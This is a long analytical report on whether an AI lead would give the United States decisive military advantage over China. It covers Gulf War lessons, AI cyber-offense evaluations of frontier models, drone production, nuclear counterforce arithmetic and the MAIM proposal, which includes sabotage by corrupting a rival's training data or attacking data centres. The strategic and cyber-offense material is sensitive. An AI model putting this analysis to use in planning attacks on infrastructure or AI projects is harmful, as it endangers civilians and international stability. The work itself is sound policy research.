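When the Iraqis corrected both errors, American losses rose from two vehicles to almost 50, more than 70 percent of the force, even with the best technology. In another run, the Iraqis made both errors, but the Americans advanced in a straggling formation and lost more than 25 vehicles. These results are evidence against the idea that a 20-year lead in technology wins by itself.

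The table also partly supports Aschenbrenner. Correcting only one error hardly helped the Iraqis against the best technology, so a defender facing much better weapons has to do almost everything right. The runs cover one small battle in a sandstorm and are weak evidence on their own, but they agree with what happened to the Marines and in the California exercises.

Biddle concluded that new technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but has much less effect on the balance between equally skilled ones. Superintelligence complicates this conclusion because it could supply skill as well as weapons. Every drone in a swarm could fly as well as the best one, and an AI adviser could detect an enemy's mistake within seconds.

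However, the follower would also have AI advisers. A commander using a system six months behind the best would still get advice to dig in the tanks and post lookouts. For the Gulf War to repeat, the leader's AI would have to find mistakes that the follower's AI could not detect. That might happen during an intelligence explosion, but it seems unlikely at the pace of progress so far.

### How far the comparison applies to China

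A century of military progress in less than a decade, as Aschenbrenner describes, would be about ten times the normal speed. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, similar to the Coalition's lead over Iraq in 1991, but a lead of six months would equal only five years. The Coalition also had its advanced weapons in service, with trained crews, before the war began. A country whose designs are 20 years ahead may have only a slight lead in the weapons its soldiers can use.

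Iraq had bought most of its tanks and aircraft abroad and could not replace them during the 1991 Gulf War. China makes its own and has had more than three decades to study what happened to Iraq. According to Malkasian, China and Russia built air defences and long-range missiles that military analysts generally consider good enough to stop a 1991-style air campaign. American forces no longer expect to have the control of the air that made so many Iraqi errors fatal.

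The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) reports that the main lesson China's military drew from the war was that its services needed to fight together, and argues that it neglected the role of superior training. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so nobody knows how its troops would perform. If they made as many mistakes as Iraq's Republican Guard did, the United States could do them great damage with a modest technological lead.

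Nuclear weapons are the biggest difference. Malkasian notes that American strategists of the 1990s could plan wide-ranging air strikes because they had no nuclear competitor to worry about. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a massive advantage in conventional forces would not make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed equal. A conventional advantage could still decide a limited war, for example over Taiwan, if neither side threatened the other's survival.

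### Cyberattack

A cyberattack needs no factory, and copying the program costs almost nothing. Mitre asks what the US government would do if a company could produce the equivalent of a million top programmers on demand. His example of a wonder weapon is a "splendid first cyber strike" that leaves the victim unable to respond with a cyberattack, though the victim would still have its missiles. Aschenbrenner goes further and suggests that superhuman hacking could shut down whole militaries.

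The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has built a simulated company network to measure how much of a cyberattack AI can complete unaided. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's model became the first to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had succeeded in six of ten attempts and completed a second simulation that no model had finished before.

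Those networks are much easier targets than a military command system. The model starts with access, nobody is defending the network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI says it cannot be sure the model could attack well-defended systems. Many military networks have no connection to the internet and run unusual software that an attacker can't buy and practise on. Their operators can also disconnect a suspicious machine or switch to a backup.

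The simulation counts an attack as a success no matter when the model completes the final step, but an air force needs the enemy's radar to fail when its aircraft arrive. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, including some that Ukraine's forces relied on. The Ukrainians switched to other links and kept fighting. A better attack might have disabled those links too, but Russia would still have needed soldiers to take advantage of the confusion.

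Tests on real products provide stronger evidence than tests on simulated networks. The security firm Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on current software and devices with no planted flaws. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, but it solved none of the hardest challenges and never broke into a fully hardened target. Armies use a lot of commercial software, so such flaws would matter to them, especially in supply and transport.

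A cyber lead could be valuable even if it lasted only a few months. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the best closed models. These figures imply that the leader's AI can handle tasks about two to three times as long as the follower's. The latest American models have improved faster than AISI estimated in February, so the ratio may now be higher.

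The leader could use that period to repair its own software and collect flaws in the rival's. The rival can also use AI to look for flaws in its own software, and each attack gives it a chance to find and fix one. An attacker that wants to disable everything at once therefore has to keep many separate flaws secret until it attacks. Cyberattack is the most plausible way for a lead of months to produce a sudden military advantage, but no public test has come close to showing that AI could disable a major power's armed forces.

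### Drones and factories

Drones are simple enough to be designed in weeks, so the number a country can build matters more than it does for fighter aircraft. Ukraine made roughly two million drones in 2024. Aschenbrenner envisions self-multiplying robot factories that would produce "billions of drones" and millions of missile interceptors.

The world has the materials to build a billion small drones. If each had a 100 watt-hour battery, they would need 100 gigawatt-hours of batteries, about a tenth of world demand in 2024. But China makes more than three quarters of the world's lithium-ion batteries and most of the rare-earth magnets used in drone motors. The United States would have to build much of that supply chain before it could build the drones.

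China's industrial base is also larger in most other respects that matter for mass production. China makes about 12 times as much steel as the United States. American naval intelligence estimated in 2023 that China's shipbuilding capacity, most of it civilian, was more than 200 times America's. The Chinese company DJI is by far the largest maker of civilian drones. In 2023 the Pentagon announced its Replicator programme, which aimed for only thousands of drones by August 2025, although the Pentagon has since planned for hundreds of thousands.

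The United States is stronger in jet engines, submarines and advanced chips. Its allies South Korea and Japan are the largest shipbuilders after China. These strengths would help most in a war that a few excellent weapons could decide quickly, and less if both sides used up their best missiles in the first weeks and had to replace them.

AI could reduce the number of drones a country needs. A drone that hits its target 80 percent of the time does the work of four that hit 20 percent of the time, and good software can guide a drone to its target after the enemy has jammed its radio link. But an enemy that captures such a drone can study it, and a country with slightly worse software could still win if it had ten times as many drones.

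Self-multiplying factories might overcome China's advantage if they multiplied fast enough. Suppose China can make ten times as many drones as the United States and its output stays constant. American output would have to double a little more than three times to match it. That would take over three years if output doubled every year, which is far longer than the present lead in AI. It would take less than seven months if output doubled every two months. Aschenbrenner's argument requires a rate close to the faster one, unless the lead in AI also grows. He writes that if China can do one thing better than the United States, "it's building stuff", and he thinks it could outbuild America in power for the largest computing clusters.

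Geography adds to the difficulty. Most of the small drones in Ukraine fly no more than about 20 kilometres, and the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. Longer-range drones could cross it from the Chinese coast. American drones would first have to cross the Pacific, or already be stationed in Taiwan, Japan or the Philippines, so the United States would need ships, aircraft and bases as well as drone factories.

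### Money and organisation

Mitre says the history of military innovation suggests that being able to adopt a technology matters more than inventing it first. He cites *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), in which the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that adoption depends on how much money a new way of fighting requires and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Civilian demand can lower the cost. A force can change more easily if it experiments a lot and has not tied its identity to one kind of weapon.

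Aircraft carriers required a great deal of money and organizational change. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but by the Second World War the American and Japanese navies used carriers better. Suicide bombing costs little, yet some long-established armed groups, such as the Irish Republican Army, never adopted it. Horowitz attributes this to their settled habits.

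By this measure, money should be a smaller obstacle to adopting military AI than it was to adopting aircraft carriers. Businesses and consumers pay for most of the development, and a country can copy or buy a model it could not have trained. Organisation is a greater obstacle. An air force run by pilots has to accept uncrewed aircraft, and commanders have to decide which choices to leave to a machine. A superintelligence could draw up an excellent reorganisation plan, but generals and politicians could still reject it.

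It is hard to say which country would adapt better. American officers have recent combat experience and are used to giving junior commanders freedom to act, but the Pentagon often takes a decade or more to buy a major weapon, and legislators protect factories in their districts that make older weapons. China can more easily order factories to change what they make, but its army answers to the Communist Party, and political officers share authority with commanders. Leaders who distrust their generals might welcome machines that obey orders, or they might fear the people who control those machines.

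Exercises and intelligence reports would give each government only a rough idea of how well the other had adapted. Before the Gulf War, many of America's best analysts tried to predict how many casualties the Coalition would suffer against Iraq's army, which was one of the largest in the world. According to Biddle, every published forecast was too high by a factor of at least about three, and most by a factor of more than ten.

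## Could superintelligence defeat nuclear deterrence?

Superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence only if it enabled a country to stop nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons, and if the attacking country's leaders believed in advance that the attack would work. The analysts who overestimated Coalition losses before the Gulf War did no harm, but leaders who underestimated their own losses before launching a nuclear attack could lose several cities. Both conditions might eventually be met, but a rival with hundreds of warheads and a few years' warning has many cheap ways to prevent this.

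### Why retaliation matters so much

Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear first strike, protects even a country that is much weaker than its enemy. Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) point out in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* that the United States struggles to get its way with Russia and North Korea, even though its economy is almost 15 times as large as Russia's and almost 1,000 times as large as North Korea's.

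In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy explains that the outcome of a dispute between nuclear powers depends less on wealth and weapons than on which side cares more and is willing to take more risk. A stronger country can still impose sanctions, but it cannot safely demand that a nuclear-armed rival give up its government or territory.

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) challenge the case for racing to build AGI. In the version published by LawAI, a research institute, they argue that if AGI leaves deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not rule the world. If AGI threatens deterrence, they argue, everyone is in danger whoever wins, because countries will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate. This second claim assumes that the threatened country notices in time to act.

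Experts disagree about how certain retaliation has to be to deter an attack. The political scientist Daryl Press says in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* that many academics think even a small chance of losing a couple of cities will deter almost anyone. Nearly all nuclear-armed governments want more certainty than that from their own forces. China was the exception for decades, but it is now building a force that could reliably survive an attack.

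### The two arsenals

The United States has about six times as many usable warheads as China. These estimates for 2026 come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Status of World Nuclear Forces, 2026* (2026):

| Warheads | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed with missiles or at bomber bases | 1,770 | 34 |
| In reserve | 1,930 | 586 |
| Total usable | 3,700 | 620 |
| Retired but not yet dismantled | 1,342 | 0 |

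American warheads sit on missiles in silos, on submarines and at air bases. Submarines carry more than half of the deployed long-range warheads. China also has silos, submarines and bombers, as well as missiles carried on large trucks. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that China now has more land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles than the United States or Russia, and cites a Pentagon assessment that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. Even if China passed 1,000 warheads by 2030, its stockpile would be only about a quarter of America's, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear-armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*.

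China stores most of its warheads separately from its missiles. A surprise attack in peacetime would therefore face far fewer ready weapons than an attack during a crisis, when China would probably have sent the warheads to its missile crews.

### Hitting silos

A counterforce attack targets an enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. Silos are the easiest targets because they cannot move. For most of the Cold War, concrete and steel protected them because missiles usually landed too far away to destroy them. Press and his colleague Keir Lieber argued in 2017 that more accurate missiles had ended this protection. Their Belfer Center summary, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, estimates that one warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and would now have about a 90 percent chance.

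Three such warheads would destroy a silo 99.9 percent of the time, if their errors were independent. An attack on 200 silos would then take 600 warheads, a little over a third of the long-range warheads the United States has deployed. Press explains that halving the average miss distance also lets an attacker use a warhead with one eighth of the yield, which could greatly reduce deaths from fallout.

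A country can protect its silo-based missiles now by launching them when it detects an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. Missiles from the other side of the world take about half an hour to arrive, but *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) notes that a submarine could fire on a low path and hit a target 2,000 kilometres away in ten minutes. Such an attack would not need superintelligence. China is still developing the early-warning system it would need to react that quickly, and a country that relies on such a system could launch because of a false alarm.

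### Finding submarines

A submarine on patrol is much harder to destroy, because the attacker has to find it first. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so hunters rely mainly on sound, and only low-frequency sound travels far. Modern submarines are hardly louder than the sea around them. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other.

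The ocean is also enormous. Suppose an underwater drone could detect a quiet submarine five kilometres away in any direction. It would cover about 79 square kilometres, so covering the Pacific would take about two million drones. Each would need months of power and a way to report detections.

AI could combine many faint clues to a submarine's location, including sonar, the magnetic disturbance caused by its steel hull, and slight surface wakes that radar satellites might detect. Pimpale proposes adding satellites with lasers, which he says could detect submarines up to 200 metres deep in clear weather, and then using drones to follow each submarine.

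Physics limits how far away lasers and magnetic sensors can detect a submarine. Even in the clearest ocean water, blue light loses about two thirds of its strength every 50 metres, so a laser pulse that travels down 200 metres and back returns with less than a thousandth of its energy. The magnetic disturbance from a submarine's hull weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor ten times as sensitive can detect it from only about twice as far away.

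But a navy hunting submarines does not have to search the whole ocean. According to Press, the United States followed every deployed Soviet missile submarine during some periods of the Cold War. It learned their habits and watched the routes they had to take, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet Union often didn't know how exposed its submarines were. Press calls submarines "fail-deadly" because the safest part of an arsenal can become the most vulnerable without any sign of the change. Even then, the United States could not have disarmed the Soviet Union, which also had many missiles on land.

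Chinese submarines have to pass through straits to reach the open Pacific, while American ones sail directly into two oceans. China can avoid the straits by keeping its submarines in defended waters near its coast, from which its newest missiles can reach parts of the United States. It could also jam the sensors used to find its submarines, or confuse them by playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues argue in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press gave no technically valid reason to think the American submarine force was vulnerable. But if submarines did become easy to find throughout the oceans, the United States would lose more than China, because it keeps a much larger share of its warheads at sea.

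In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster than it otherwise would. Ten years at that speed would equal a century of ordinary progress, so sensors in 2040 would be as good as those otherwise expected in 2130. Before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines went on its first patrol, sensing technology would already be 50 years beyond what had been expected at the end of that submarine's life.

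Pruet and colleagues offer this scenario as an illustration, not a prediction. They say AI might help find superconductors for cheaper, more practical magnetic sensors, but no breakthrough has been confirmed. Even a century of research can't recover a signal that the sea has absorbed, and a country would still have to build and deploy the sensors. The scenario is most worrying if AI speeds up research in only one country, because the other country's work on quieter hulls and better decoys would fall behind.

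### Tracking mobile launchers

Missile trucks can hide in tunnels, under bridges and beneath camouflage nets. In 1991 the Coalition controlled the air over Iraq but still had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. American sensors have improved greatly since then, and AI suits this kind of search because satellites, aircraft and listening stations probably collect far more data than human analysts can examine. China also parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures for training AI to recognise them.

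A mobile launcher that has been found can still drive away before a warhead arrives. Suppose a satellite spots a launcher that can travel at 60 kilometres an hour, and a warhead lands 15 minutes later. The launcher could by then be anywhere within 15 kilometres, an area of about 700 square kilometres. If each warhead destroys launchers within three kilometres, the attacker needs at least 25 warheads to cover that area, or at least 100 if the launcher can drive twice as fast. The real numbers would be smaller because roads limit where the launcher can go. An attacker that could watch the launcher continuously and steer a missile towards it would need only one warhead.

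Defenders can therefore achieve a lot with faster trucks, dummy vehicles, nets over roads and fewer radio messages. In a crisis they could also shoot down satellites. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Edward Geist of RAND thinks AI may help deception more than detection and become a "fog of war machine". Press doubts this, because AI is especially good at finding faint patterns in noise. But a system that has learned how launchers behave in peacetime might fail if their crews changed their routines on the first day of a war.

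### Disabling command and control

An attacker could also leave the weapons intact and block the order to fire them. A nuclear command system includes warning satellites, radars, command posts and the radio links that carry orders. Cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to disrupt it.

The physical parts of nuclear command systems are hard to destroy. Winter-Levy and Lalwani say that China, Russia and the United States have some command bunkers at least 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not reach them. An attacker may already know where these bunkers are, so better intelligence does not help. The American command system has more than 150 component systems, and governments use a mix of software and radio frequencies so that one flaw does not disable everything. Pimpale thinks hackers are unlikely to break launch-on-warning systems outright but could confuse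 or delay them. A delay would help an attacker that could destroy the launchers in the meantime.

Governments also plan for the loss of their commanders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the captain to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to retaliate if its leaders were dead. Such arrangements make retaliation more certain but accidental war more likely. That risk is one reason Washington and Beijing agreed in 2024 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. If Chinese crews cannot fire until they receive an order and a warhead from storage, China may be more vulnerable than Britain to a break in communications.

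Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* warns that the United States may strike an enemy's nuclear command system during a conventional war, even while trying to avoid escalation. The enemy might mistake this for the start of a disarming strike and use its nuclear weapons before losing them.

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner suggests sabotaging the weapons directly, with millions or billions of mouse-sized drones. Today's small drones are far from capable of this. The Black Hornet 3, a 33-gram military drone, flies for about 25 minutes, and China's new silos are far inland. Larger vehicles would have to carry the drones most of the way, or the drones would have to hide and recharge for days. If China caught even one drone, it could discover the whole plan.

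### Intercepting what survives

If a first strike had already destroyed most of the arsenal, missile defence would only have to stop the remaining warheads. It would still have to find them among decoys and hit them while they travel at about 20 times the speed of sound. A light balloon can work as a decoy because there is no air in space to slow it, so it travels like a heavy warhead. AI could look for small differences between the two, but a rival can hide or falsify the test data it would learn from.

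Press thinks defences are becoming good enough to "mop up" a few surviving missiles. He cites new American naval radars that are 35 times as sensitive as older ones. Because a radar's range grows with the fourth root of its sensitivity, the new ones can detect targets about 2.4 times as far away, which greatly enlarges the area that one ship can protect. Winter-Levy is more doubtful. He says the United States is discussing a system that could cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

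Pimpale argues that AI will make defence cheap. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor costs $10 million, so a defender who tries to keep up runs out of money. He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s for whoever leads in AI. That would only bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile. He then imagines interceptors at $100,000, which would require a hundredfold reduction.

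Pimpale's evidence for a tenfold fall in costs is also thin. He examines two companies that launch satellites and finds that research, development and administration account for roughly half to 70 percent of their spending. If AI did all of that work for free, their costs would fall to between a third and a half of what they are now. He is right that manufacturing and parts also include a lot of office work, but those costs would have to fall by more than two thirds as well to reach his figure.

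He also proposes putting tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to catch missiles that a first strike had missed. At any moment, most would be over the wrong part of the world. If one in 50 was within reach, a fleet of 20,000 would have 400 available. That could be enough to stop a few missiles, but China would see the fleet going up and could build more missiles, more decoys or weapons to shoot a gap in it. A country can also bypass missile defences. Russia is developing a nuclear-armed torpedo with a range of thousands of kilometres, and a government might smuggle a bomb into an enemy port.

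### The arithmetic of a first strike

Suppose a country has 100 launchers with one missile each, and an attacker destroys each launcher with probability *p*. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is *p*^100. At 99 percent this is only about 37 percent, and at 99.9 percent it is about 90 percent. Adding a defence that intercepts each surviving missile with probability *q* changes the chance that nothing gets through to

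(1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))^100

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of intercepting each missile | Chance that nothing gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0 | 90% |
| 99% | 50% | 61% |
| 99% | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 0 | 0.003% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |

A defence that stops 90 percent of missiles therefore helps an attacker as much as improving its strike from 99 to 99.9 percent. This is why even a mediocre missile defence worries a country with a small arsenal. That country can respond by adding targets. If it has 400 launchers, a strike with a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each one has only a 67 percent chance of destroying them all. Empty silos also help if the attacker can't tell which ones are empty.

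Submarines change the calculation because each one that survives keeps all its missiles. China's current missile submarines carry 12 each. If one escaped and fired them all, a defence that stopped 90 percent of missiles would have only a 28 percent chance of stopping all 12, even if each carried a single warhead.

The assumption of independence can also fail in the attacker's favour. Suppose all 100 launchers need an order from one command system. An attacker that destroys each launcher with 99 percent probability has a 37 percent chance of preventing retaliation. If it also has a 50 percent chance of breaking the command system, that rises to 68 percent, because surviving launchers cannot fire without an order. An attacker that could break the command system 99 percent of the time would prevent retaliation 99 percent of the time without destroying any launchers. A country protects itself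 by giving its forces several separate ways to receive orders and by using different kinds of weapons.

Shared failures can also hurt the attacker. If China found a way to make its mobile launchers look like ordinary trucks to the American AI, dozens of them might survive together. An analyst who assumed independent errors would have judged this almost impossible.

### Having the capability and trusting it

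A president could misjudge whether the United States was able to disarm China, either by doubting a real capability or by trusting one that did not exist. Lalwani asks what a president would do if advisers said that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. Acting on that claim could mean launching hundreds of nuclear weapons, and the United States could lose cities if the system was wrong.

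The military could test parts of the plan. A navy can follow submarines for months, and analysts can check an AI's guesses about launchers against later pictures. But the military couldn't rehearse destroying every launcher and submarine within the same few minutes. It also couldn't safely test malware on China's real command system, because China might find and fix the flaw it exploits or think a war had begun.

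Suppose the advisers calculate a 90 percent chance of complete success, but the president thinks there is a 20 percent chance that they have made a basic mistake and many missiles will survive. The overall chance of success is then 72 percent. Making the weapons more accurate would not help much, because most of the remaining risk comes from the possible mistake. Superintelligence might find such a mistake, but then the president would have to trust a machine whose reasoning no human could fully check.

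A first strike can be tempting even if it would leave China with some nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy describes a long-standing American policy called damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Many academics reject it because they think any nuclear retaliation would be devastating enough to deter an attack. Their view seems right in peacetime, when a president has no reason to risk even two cities. But in a severe crisis, a president who expected China to strike anyway might see an imperfect first strike as the less terrible choice.

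The capability would also be difficult to use as a threat. The United States could publish the positions of China's submarines to prove that it knew them, but China would then move the submarines and look for the leak. China might fear the capability even if it did not exist. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI able to find submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate. A frightened government might let junior officers launch missiles or order its forces to fire at the first warning, so a false belief in American superiority could cause a nuclear war.

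An intelligence explosion lasting weeks would give China little time to build countermeasures. But if China knew about the danger, it could disperse its missile trucks in hours and send submarines to sea in days. China would be least likely to notice a breakthrough in analyzing data that the United States already collects. Satellites and interceptors are easier to see, because the United States would have to manufacture them and launch them on rockets.

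### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States has already held a lead over a rival that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union's first nuclear test in August 1949.

The nuclear monopoly made it easier for the United States to send most of its soldiers home while still promising to protect Western Europe. It probably gave European governments more confidence as they rebuilt their economies and joined NATO in 1949. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, President Harry Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, although they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. The Soviets did not attack the aircraft that supplied the city, but it is hard to tell how much the bombers had to do with that.

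The American nuclear monopoly did not get the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Stalin started the Berlin blockade a few months later. He also rejected an American plan to put atomic energy under international control and kept building his own bomb.

Some people in the West wanted to use the American nuclear monopoly before it ended. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war if it would not accept international control. But the United States had only nine bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948. In 1949 a committee of American officers studied a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack could kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry, but would not by itself make the country surrender. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have occupied much of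 Western Europe.

Leaders also had political and moral reasons for restraint. According to Winter-Levy, they did not think the public would tolerate a preemptive nuclear attack, and they did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor. American intelligence thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in 1953, so leaders thought they had more time than they did. In 1950, after the monopoly ended, a secret government strategy paper called for a huge military build-up but still rejected preventive war, partly because many Americans would find it "repugnant".

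This history is good evidence that a country doesn't automatically use a temporary advantage to dominate its rival. It is much weaker evidence about what a country would do if it could disarm its rival almost without bloodshed, because the United States never had that option. Low-yield weapons or sabotage could remove much of the moral objection, and robot armies could remove the problem of occupying a large country. The case also covers only one government, and Stalin might have behaved differently if he had held the monopoly.

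In another respect, attacking would be more dangerous now than in 1948. China could destroy several American cities with a handful of surviving missiles, which the Soviet Union could not do then because it had no way to hit them with nuclear weapons. A president would also be using a new disarming capability for the first time, without the assurance Truman had that his bombs worked. And China could threaten American data centres years before such a capability was ready, whereas Stalin had no good way to stop the American bomb programme.

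## Could each side deter the other by threatening to sabotage its AI projects?

The United States and China could probably each delay the other's most advanced AI projects by sabotaging them. But the threat of sabotage would stop a race only if each government could recognise a dangerous project in time and gained something by holding back. Neither condition clearly holds today. Even if neither government adopts such a threat as policy, attacks are still a danger, because a country that expects its rival to gain permanent dominance has a reason to attack before that happens.

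### Why promises of restraint are hard to believe

Two countries could usually avoid a war by agreeing beforehand to roughly the outcome they expect from it. In the 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War", the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fight anyway. One reason he gave is that governments bluff about their strength, so both may expect to win. Another is the commitment problem, which arises when one country is about to become much stronger.

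Suppose the United States and China are disputing something worth 100. A war would cost each side 10, and the United States would win it 60 percent of the time. China can expect 30 from a war and the United States 50, so both prefer any settlement that gives China between 30 and 50. Now suppose that superintelligence will make an American victory certain next year. The United States could then get 90 by fighting, and would have no reason to leave China more than 10. China does better by fighting now, when it can expect 30. Both countries would prefer a lasting deal that gave China 40 to a war now, but next year nothing would make the United States keep the deal.

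This is a serious problem for any plan simply to win the race. Aschenbrenner hopes that a victorious United States would offer China non-interference, but China's leaders would have to decide whether to trust that offer while they could still act. Their reason to attack the American project would grow stronger as it neared success. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help countries make binding commitments, but this would help only if the method worked before the balance of power shifted and if Beijing trusted it.

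Nuclear weapons weaken the motive for war. If each side lost 60 in a war instead of 10, China could expect a net loss of 20 from fighting now. Next year, the United States would gain only 40 even from a certain victory, so China could still bargain for as much as 60. The motive returns if superintelligence lets the United States disarm China and fight with few losses.

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. American officials also considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964, but decided against it. None of these countries had nuclear weapons at the time. Against a nuclear-armed rival, a limited or secret attack on the AI project is more plausible than open war.

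### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, thinks governments could turn this motive into a form of deterrence. He wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang. They argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival kept control of it, and that states will therefore disable threatening projects before they succeed. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from a bid for dominance. The three call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

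The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect AI to follow the course of nuclear weapons, from one country's attempt at a monopoly to mutual vulnerability. However, nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, while MAIM threatens to stop a project before it is finished. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) says that MAIM has more in common with American action against Iran's nuclear programme than with mutual assured destruction.

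The proposed steps escalate, starting with espionage to find out what the rival is building. A state might then try covert sabotage, for example by having an insider or a hacker corrupt the training data to make the new model worse than expected. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply with malware, and after that it could fire missiles at the building. Threats against targets unrelated to AI are a last resort. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the milder steps would be enough.

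*Superintelligence Strategy* combines deterrence with two other policies. Nonproliferation would keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into the models. Competitiveness would strengthen the United States through measures such as making more AI chips at home and buying more drones. Under this plan, the United States and China would keep competing in most areas, but neither would try to build superintelligence alone.

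The three policies partly conflict. MAIM works best if Chinese spies can see what American laboratories are doing, but better protection against terrorists would keep out some spies. Domestic chip factories would make the United States less dependent on Taiwan, but also harder to sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept that states would have to deliberately stay somewhat vulnerable. They suggest building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few civilians, and not fortifying them in ways a rival would find alarming.

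Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't make clear whether they are predicting such a standoff or recommending it. They seem to be doing both. The prediction could be right even if the recommendation is bad, because governments might sabotage each other without achieving stable deterrence.

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), stability requires each side to be able to see enough of the other's work and to be capable of meaningful sabotage. The threat must be believable, and both sides need to know roughly what would trigger it. A country that holds back must also end up better off than one that races and risks an attack.

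### When sabotage pays

For the country that is behind, sabotage is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > *C* + *E*

where *p* is the chance that the sabotage succeeds and *L* is the expected loss from being dominated. *C* is the cost of the attack, and *E* is the expected cost of escalation, meaning the added chance of a war multiplied by the damage it would do. *L* is itself a product: how bad domination would be, multiplied by the chance that it would happen without sabotage.

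Suppose China's leaders rate domination by the United States as a loss of 100 and a major war as a loss of 150. They think that an American project has a 30 percent chance of leading to domination, so *L* is 30. They are considering two attacks:

| | Cyberattack | Missile strike |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (*p*) | 40% | 80% |
| Expected benefit (*p* × *L*) | 12 | 24 |
| Cost of the attack (*C*) | 1 | 3 |
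| Added chance of a major war | 5% | 25% |
| Expected cost of escalation (*E*) | 7.5 | 37.5 |
| Total cost (*C* + *E*) | 8.5 | 40.5 |
| The attack pays if the chance of domination is above | 21% | 51% |

The cyberattack is worthwhile, but the missile strike is not. If China's leaders thought domination was only 10 percent likely, neither attack would be worthwhile. If they thought it was 90 percent likely, both would be, and the missile strike would have the greater net benefit.

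All the numbers are invented, but they show how strongly the decision depends on what leaders believe about AI. Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND study what creates pressure for such attacks in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and ask whether AGI could tempt states into war to secure its advantages or deny them to a rival. The newsletter Import AI sums up the answer in a later version of their study as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". It sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because telling leaders what AI might do could also make them more likely to attack.

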